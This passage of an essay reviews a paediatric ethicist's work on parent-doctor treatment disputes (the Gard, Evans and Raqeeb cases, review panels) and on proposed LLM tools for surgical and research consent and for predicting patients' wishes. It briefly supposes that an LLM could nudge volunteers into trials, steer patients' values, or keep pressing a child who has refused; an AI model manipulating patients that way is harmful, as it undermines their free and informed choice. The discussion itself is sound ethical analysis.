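To defend the first, they invent Adam, a six-year-old who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a car accident that killed his mother. His father looks after him at home, and a legal settlement pays for his care. They think that if Adam's doctor went to court, English law would require tube feeding to stop, because Adam gets no benefit from it and his father's wishes don't count. They find this plainly wrong, since feeding him does him no harm. They would therefore let courts overrule parents only to prevent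 significant harm, the test the Gards' lawyers proposed. Courts would still overrule parents who refuse clearly beneficial treatment, like the Michigan couple whose newborn died after they relied on prayer to cure the baby's jaundice.

An essay on Alfie Evans in the New Law Journal contains a good objection to this test. The writer defends the judges' refusal to adopt it, and notes that the treatment on offer was unlikely to cause Alfie significant harm, although his brain was beyond recovery. His parents might therefore have won under a harm test. In their book, Wilkinson and Savulescu suggest that changing the test would hardly affect verdicts, because hospitals go to court only when they think what the parents want is harmful. The Evans case looks like a counterexample. They could reply that parents ought to win if treatment cannot harm their child, but then they would have to give up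 the claim that little would change.

They partly disagree with Mr Justice Francis on their second ground, scarce resources. A child in a British intensive care unit stays about six and a half days on average, and they estimate that the bed Charlie occupied during five months of litigation could have served 22 children. On this question they want consensus, because no health service can pay for everything that somebody reasonably wants. They compare trying to do so to letting each pupil in a class cut whatever slice of a cake seems fair. Parents in countries with plenty of intensive care beds can therefore have more freedom to insist on treatment than parents in poor countries.

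### Review panels and the Gard case

The Gard litigation produced five judgments, and both the parents and the hospital staff received hate mail. Wilkinson and Savulescu would send most disputes to independent panels of doctors, ethicists and lay members instead. Health authorities would first decide which treatments are generally available and which are not. Scarce ones, such as intensive care, would be available provisionally, often for a fixed trial period. The panel would then consider two questions separately:

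| Is it a fair use of public resources? | Could it benefit the child? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Panel agrees or is divided | The health service can provide it |
| No | Panel is divided | Parents may move the child to a willing doctor if they can fund it |
| No | Panel agrees that it could not | Treatment normally stops |

In the last case, parents could appeal to a court if they had found a suitable professional willing to treat the child.

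Texas has had something similar since 1999. A hospital committee there can find treatment inappropriate, and the hospital may stop it if nobody else will take the patient within ten days. In a survey, the state's 202 member hospitals reported using the procedure 30 times between 2007 and 2012. This shows that a process outside the courts is possible, though not that families find it fair. Wilkinson and Savulescu want their panels to be independent of the hospital, partly so that the treating doctors' colleagues do not make the decision.

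The authors think a panel considering Charlie's case in January 2017 would almost certainly have refused to fund further ventilation, because it was expensive and he was very unlikely ever to breathe without a machine. The panel would then have considered the privately funded trip to America. Hirano would have examined Charlie, in person or by video, and explained his reasons to the panel. An American intensive care unit would have had to accept Charlie, ideally after checking that he would not take another child's place. He might then have had a trial of treatment with set goals, such as better muscle power and brain recordings. If he had not met them, the doctors would have withdrawn the ventilator.

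The authors say they cannot know how the panel would have decided. But their rule favours the parents when a panel is divided, as one that included both Wilkinson and Savulescu presumably would have been. The process Wilkinson recommends could therefore easily have allowed the treatment he argued against.

It would also let families who are rich or good at raising money get treatment that others cannot. The authors admit this is unfair but reply that stopping these families would make some children worse off and none better off. That reply holds only if the treatment does not use a bed or staff that another child needs, so the check at the receiving hospital is essential. They also estimate that the Gards' fund could have saved 533 lives if donors had given the money to a malaria charity instead, but they leave the ethics of crowdfunding for later.

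### Alfie Evans, Tafida Raqeeb and the media

In the case of Alfie Evans, which did not involve an experimental drug, the parents wanted to move their son from Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool to the Bambino Gesù hospital in Rome. Mr Justice Hayden refused because Rome could offer only a different plan for the end of Alfie's life. After Alfie died in 2018, the Catholic Herald reported that Wilkinson and Savulescu had written in the *British Medical Journal* that the controversy revealed problems with how these disputes were handled.

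The following year Tafida Raqeeb's parents won their case. Wilkinson discussed the judgment in *Raqeeb, Haastrup and Evans*, a paper he wrote with Savulescu and the lead author, James Cameron. They argue that courts sometimes struggle to identify a child's best interests and so may reach inconsistent conclusions. They do not think the law necessarily has to change, but they want decisions to rest on distributive justice, the fair sharing of limited resources. This could make verdicts more consistent, since it is easier to compare costs and chances of survival than the value of two barely conscious lives. But distributive justice gives no reason to refuse treatment when the parents can pay for all of it and their child takes nobody else's bed.

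Wilkinson gave interviews to the BBC, CNN, Sky and others during these controversies. The University of Oxford counts more than 30 media appearances. It quotes the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists report science, praising him as one of very few doctors offering "impartial, evidence-based expertise". "Impartial" is an odd description, because he had argued one side of the Gard case in *The Lancet*. He also advised the scriptwriters of the BBC hospital drama *Holby City* on a story about parents in conflict with doctors. Journalists and producers clearly valued his help, but the evidence that he changed the public's understanding is weaker, consisting largely of audience figures and admiring comments on social media.

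### The Royal College guidance

Wilkinson was the fourth of five authors named on the 2015 Royal College guidelines on limiting treatment. The guidelines replaced criteria that the University of Oxford describes as ambiguous, and gave judges wording to quote. Oxford does not identify which passages he wrote. The judges in the 13 cases that cite the guidelines may have reached the same decisions without them.

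His personal role is clearer in *Re M* (2020), a case about whether a child had died. When introducing an expert report, Sir Andrew McFarlane said Wilkinson's expertise and his part in developing the guidelines were directly relevant.

In 2019 he co-wrote *Achieving Consensus*, the college's advice on preventing, recognising and managing conflict with families. The advice is compatible with the book he and Savulescu had just published in favour of dissensus, because they objected only to making agreement a condition for acting. Their book also recommends mediation, in which a neutral outsider helps the two sides negotiate, and better training in communication. After a pilot course at one British children's hospital, staff said they were better at spotting conflict and calming it. Wilkinson and Savulescu acknowledge that few studies have formally tested ways to reduce conflict over these decisions.

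## AI in consent and in predicting what patients want

Wilkinson's earliest known paper on AI, *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023), appeared in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. It examined whether hospitals could use a large language model (LLM) to help obtain patients' consent to surgery. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and can hold a conversation and answer questions. Jemima Allen, a paediatrics researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, was first author, and Wilkinson was the last of four.

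Wilkinson does not seem to have explained publicly why he took up the subject. His colleagues probably played a part, since he is himself affiliated with Monash and the second author, Brian Earp, worked at the same Oxford centre, but this is an inference. Wilkinson has also written with the philosopher Neil Levy about how patients rely on other people when they make decisions. One of his AI papers builds on that work, but it came out in 2024, after *Consent-GPT*.

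Allen has since been first author of papers with Wilkinson on consent to research, children's consent and patient autonomy. Wilkinson has also spoken in Oxford about AI. Oxford Talks lists him at a May 2025 roundtable called "When the Doctor and the AI Disagree", and OxTalks lists a January 2026 talk on AI, medical ethics and the future of decisions about children.

### Consent-GPT

Consent to an operation usually involves two conversations. The surgeon and patient first discuss the options and agree in principle on surgery. Later, somebody explains the procedure and its risks in detail, and the patient signs a form. Surgeons often leave this second conversation to a junior doctor, who may not be well prepared for it. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks.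 In a study of Irish surgical interns, 73% had never had a senior colleague supervise them while they took consent. Patients also commonly have the second conversation on the morning of surgery, which leaves them little time to reconsider.

Consent-GPT is a hypothetical LLM application that would take over the junior doctor's role in seeking consent. In the paper's example, Jane, a mother of three, wants an operation to block her fallopian tubes so that she cannot become pregnant again. She gets a link to the app and can ask it questions at home for several weeks. Her doctor receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day of the operation.

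An LLM can give false information fluently, so Wilkinson and his co-authors want formal tests of its accuracy before any hospital uses it. They add that junior doctors make mistakes too, and that a transcript would at least let somebody check what the patient was told. The transcripts would have the same protection as other electronic medical records. They note that patients might click through the conversation without reading it, as people do with terms and conditions, and suggest that the app could ask questions to check that patients are paying attention. They admit that nobody yet knows whether patients would trust it.

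Responsibility is a harder problem. The surgeon would still be responsible for making sure the consent was valid. But junior doctors are supposed to recognise when a task is beyond them and fetch someone senior, and the authors accept that an LLM could not assess its own abilities in that way. They suggest that hospitals check the consent the LLM obtains and that developers share liability for faults. If surgeons have to read every transcript carefully, though, the app may not save them much time.

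A sample conversation in the paper shows why someone would need to read the app's exchanges with patients. Jane tells the app that she isn't sure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. It replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps a doctor or counsellor. This is sensible advice, but her remark should also make a doctor wonder whether she is under pressure. The app would refer unresolved concerns to the surgeon but would not formally assess whether she was choosing freely.

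Wilkinson and his co-authors say that they have not explicitly argued for Consent-GPT, only that these problems give no reason to reject it out of hand. They do think that an LLM would probably do better than junior doctors where delegation is already acceptable, and that if evidence confirms this, doctors may even have a duty to use one. But a hospital could also train its junior doctors properly, and the app might not do better than a trained doctor. The question doesn't arise in places where doctors can't delegate consent. In Pennsylvania, for example, the state Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a neurosurgeon had not obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explanation to an assistant.

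In *Beyond algorithmic trust*, Sassi, Hahn and colleagues (2024) object that the paper greatly underestimates the interpersonal side of trust. A patient may trust what a doctor says about an operation partly because she trusts the doctor, and showing that an app is accurate would not replace that trust.

### Testing public opinion

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues used a UK survey to test some of this. Wilkinson was fourth of the five authors. In November 2024, 376 people read about Robin, who needs an operation to remove a diseased gallbladder. Everyone read the same transcript of a consent conversation, but the researchers told one group that Robin had been talking to Consent-GPT, another that he or she had been talking to a junior doctor, and a third that the conversation was with the surgeon.

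| Who Robin was said to be talking to | Rated the consent valid | Would be satisfied with the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent-GPT | 88% | 60% |
| Junior doctor | 96% | 93% |
| Surgeon | 98% | 97% |

Most people therefore accepted consent through the AI as valid, but many would not have been happy with it. About 17% strongly disagreed that they would be satisfied, compared with about 2% in the junior doctor's group. The quality of the explanation cannot account for this difference, because GPT-4 wrote the transcript that all three groups read, including the surgeon's group, where satisfaction was high.

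The researchers also told the AI group that Robin could use the app at any time in the two weeks before the operation, and told the others that the conversation took ten minutes, in person, on the morning of surgery. They did this to reflect how hospitals really work. The extra time should have favoured the AI, so its lower scores are striking. But the survey cannot show how much of the difference came from dislike of the AI itself and how much from a preference for meeting somebody in person. Including a video call with the surgeon as a comparison would have helped to separate the two.

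The researchers also asked whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital after a complication. The answers depended far more on whether Robin had been warned of the risk than on who gave the warning. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median answer in the AI group was 20 if the app had mentioned the risk and 81 if it had not. The medians were 10 and 71 for the junior doctor, and 10 and 75 for the surgeon.

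Participants gave opinions about an imaginary patient having one common operation. The oldest person in the final sample was 60, so the survey missed many of the people most likely to need surgery. The researchers recommend combining AI with human conversation, but they did not test this.

In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) propose that hospitals wanting to try a system like this decide how cautious to be based on the risk of introducing it. Nobody can fully explain how an LLM arrives at a particular answer, and some ethicists think this alone undermines informed consent. Under the proposal, a hospital would instead ask whether there is good scientific reason to expect the system to work, what could go wrong in practice, and how the likely harms compare with the benefits. It would then treat the system as standard, innovative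 or experimental, requiring more human oversight and stronger evidence as the risk rises.

### Consent to research and children's consent

People who volunteer for clinical research normally receive an information sheet and talk to a researcher. Ethics committees approve the sheet in advance, sometimes down to the exact phrasing, but an LLM composes its answers during the conversation. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, consider using an LLM to supplement the current process or to replace the sheet, the conversation or both. They prefer a hybrid in which volunteers first meet a researcher and then choose the LLM, the traditional process or both. The committee would approve a basic script and audit a random sample of conversations.

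The authors concede that this option would need the most work from researchers and committees, so it gives up much of the efficiency that makes LLMs attractive. They also worry about manipulation, since a drug company could design its system to nudge people into a trial. Their rule of thumb is that an LLM should be no more persuasive than a human researcher. This would be difficult to enforce because, as they also say, it may be impossible to monitor how hard human researchers push.

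Persuasion is a bigger worry with children. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (2025), Allen, Earp and Wilkinson imagine Emily, an 11-year-old gymnast whose doctors recommend surgery for a curved spine. Her father wants to go ahead, but her mother would rather continue with a brace. An LLM could explain the operation to Emily in words she understands, tell her whether she will be able to carry her school bag, and give both parents the same information even if only one can attend appointments.

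If Emily refused, however, the system could keep asking her to reconsider for much longer than a doctor would. The authors think it would probably be coercive to keep prompting a young person who has capacity (the ability to understand a decision and weigh up its consequences) and has made an informed refusal. They want the LLM to explain and record, and doctors to deal with refusals. They also want it to document disputes between parents and doctors and flag those that may need a court, rather than try to settle them. This is a much smaller role than that of the panels Wilkinson and Savulescu proposed for handling dissensus.

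The authors hope that children will tell an LLM things they would not tell a doctor in person, and want it to look for signs of anxiety or abuse. But they also think it should begin by telling the child that a paediatrician can read the conversation. Children who take in that warning may be less open.

### Helping patients decide

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, give a more philosophical reason for using LLMs. Wilkinson and Levy had argued that outside help, which they called "scaffolding", is part of making an autonomous decision. People buying a house, for example, usually look at websites, ask relatives who have done it before and pay for legal advice. Doctors, however, often think of an autonomous patient as someone who takes in the facts and decides alone. An LLM could add to patients' scaffolding by helping them work out what they value, explain their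 options to their families and ask questions they would be embarrassed to put to a busy doctor.

An LLM that helps patients clarify their values might also steer them. Researchers could compare the choices of patients who did and did not use one, but the authors point out that a difference would not prove steering, because good support should change some decisions too. They suggest checking whether patients can explain their choice in terms of their own values, and whether they stick to it. Even this would not be conclusive, because a sufficiently persuasive system could lead patients to choices that they stick to and explain fluently.

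Patients also differ in how they want to be spoken to. Wilkinson co-wrote *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which used ChatGPT-4 to show that an LLM can imitate different styles of doctor and explored letting patients choose the one they prefer.

### Predicting what an adult would have wanted

None of this helps an unconscious patient. In many countries, relatives then have to make a substituted judgement about what the patient would have chosen, and they are often wrong. One review found that they misjudged patients' wishes about end-of-life treatment in a third or more of cases.

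The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with the P4, an LLM further trained on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and past answers to questions about treatment. Wilkinson was eighth of the twelve authors, who also included Rid and Wendler.

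Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would probably want it.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to the P4's critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), which Wilkinson did not co-write. They report that other researchers have built a similar prototype that was right up to 70.6% of the time. Its developers include two critics who had doubted that a P4 could soon overcome its technical problems. If relatives are right in about two-thirds of cases, this is at best a small improvement. Researchers cannot ask the patient whether a prediction was correct, so they have to test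 these tools mainly on healthy people's answers about hypothetical illnesses. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) proposes a different AI tool for the same purpose.

### Hannah and the P5

Children raise a different problem, because many have never been able to make such decisions for themselves. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, published in September 2026, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp ask whether doctors could instead predict what a child will want later. Their hypothetical tool, the P5, would combine information about the child with data on how other people's preferences changed. Children who were old enough could answer questions directly.

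It begins with the case of Hannah, who is 12. She had leukaemia when she was four, and the chemotherapy damaged her heart. Her doctors recommend a transplant and think she will probably die within months without one. Hannah understands this but wants to go home with palliative care, and says she will not change her mind. The case is based on Hannah Jones, whose refusal of a transplant was widely reported in Britain in 2008. Jones later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

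If a P5 had predicted this, whether doctors could use the prediction to overrule Hannah would depend first on whether she already had capacity. Adults with capacity may refuse treatment even if everyone knows they will regret it, which the authors call a "right to be wrong". If adolescents with capacity have the same right, doctors could show Hannah the prediction but would have to accept her refusal. Some courts have taken a more protective view and refused to let apparently capable adolescents turn down blood transfusions. The authors do not decide between these positions.

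They think the case for a P5 is strongest for children who lack full capacity now but will probably gain it, especially adolescents. There is too little information about very young children's preferences to make predictions, so the tool would be almost useless for the newborns Wilkinson treats. They also think it would probably be wrong to use it for children who will never have capacity, because of a cognitive impairment or because they will die young. These children will never have autonomous preferences to predict, but their present wishes should still count as part of their best interests.

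Hannah is hard to classify. Several people who spoke to her thought she was mature enough to decide, and the authors discuss her as a patient who may have had capacity. Yet they end by citing her as an example of the adolescents with "future potential capacity" whom a P5 would help most. Whether she had capacity would affect the doctors' right to act on a P5's prediction, even if the prediction were the same.

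A P5 might predict either what the adult Hannah would choose if she could travel back to the moment of decision, or which decision she would later be glad of. Researchers can ask adults whether they regret a treatment they had as children, but their answers may not show what they would have chosen, because the treatment may have changed them.

A choice can shape the preferences people later use to judge it. A teenager may come to see a treatment as part of who they are, which makes them more likely to approve of it. The authors mention a disputed claim that adolescents who take puberty blockers are more likely to choose hormone treatment later. The blockers might have influenced their identity, or doctors might have correctly identified those whose gender identity would last, and the authors take no side. The opposite can happen when every option is bad and people regret whichever one they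 chose.

In Hannah's case, the authors suggest that being allowed to refuse the transplant may have given her room to change her mind, and that she might have remained opposed if doctors had forced it on her. A prediction that she would come to accept it might then have been true only as long as nobody used it to overrule her. The authors also cite Wilkinson's earlier work on self-fulfilling prophecies, because the prediction itself could influence what she later thinks. Evidence about later preferences also comes only from people who survive; if Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have asked her whether she had been right to refuse.

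Even a perfect prediction would not give Hannah's future self authority over her present self. Doctors respect the wishes an adult recorded for a time when she can no longer decide because she has a stake in what happens to her then. Hannah's adult self does not exist yet, and may never exist if she refuses the transplant. The authors think it would be incoherent to overrule her on the authority of a person who will exist only because doctors overruled her. This seems right about authority, but doctors might still have a simpler reason to treat her, which is that a long life she is glad to have would be good for her.

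The authors therefore think a P5 would be used mainly to judge best interests, rather than for substituted judgement. A prediction that Hannah would be glad of the transplant would be some evidence that it was good for her. It could also help doctors judge whether she would keep resisting treatment, since a transplant that required repeated restraint might do more harm than good. But it is hard to say how accurate a P5 would need to be. A P4 that is right 80% of the time is useful if relatives do worse, but doctors do not currently treat children by guessing their future wishes, so there is no existing accuracy rate to compare a P5 with.

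Somebody would also have to decide which future preferences count. Hannah might think differently at 18, at 40 and near the end of her life, and even the Carmentis machine could not determine which of these views should matter most. Some of her adult views might also be mistaken. A P5 could correctly predict that a child will grow up to believe most vaccines are harmful and be glad to have gone without them. The authors think doctors should take this prediction into account, but that doctors may still decide the vaccine is in the child's best interests.
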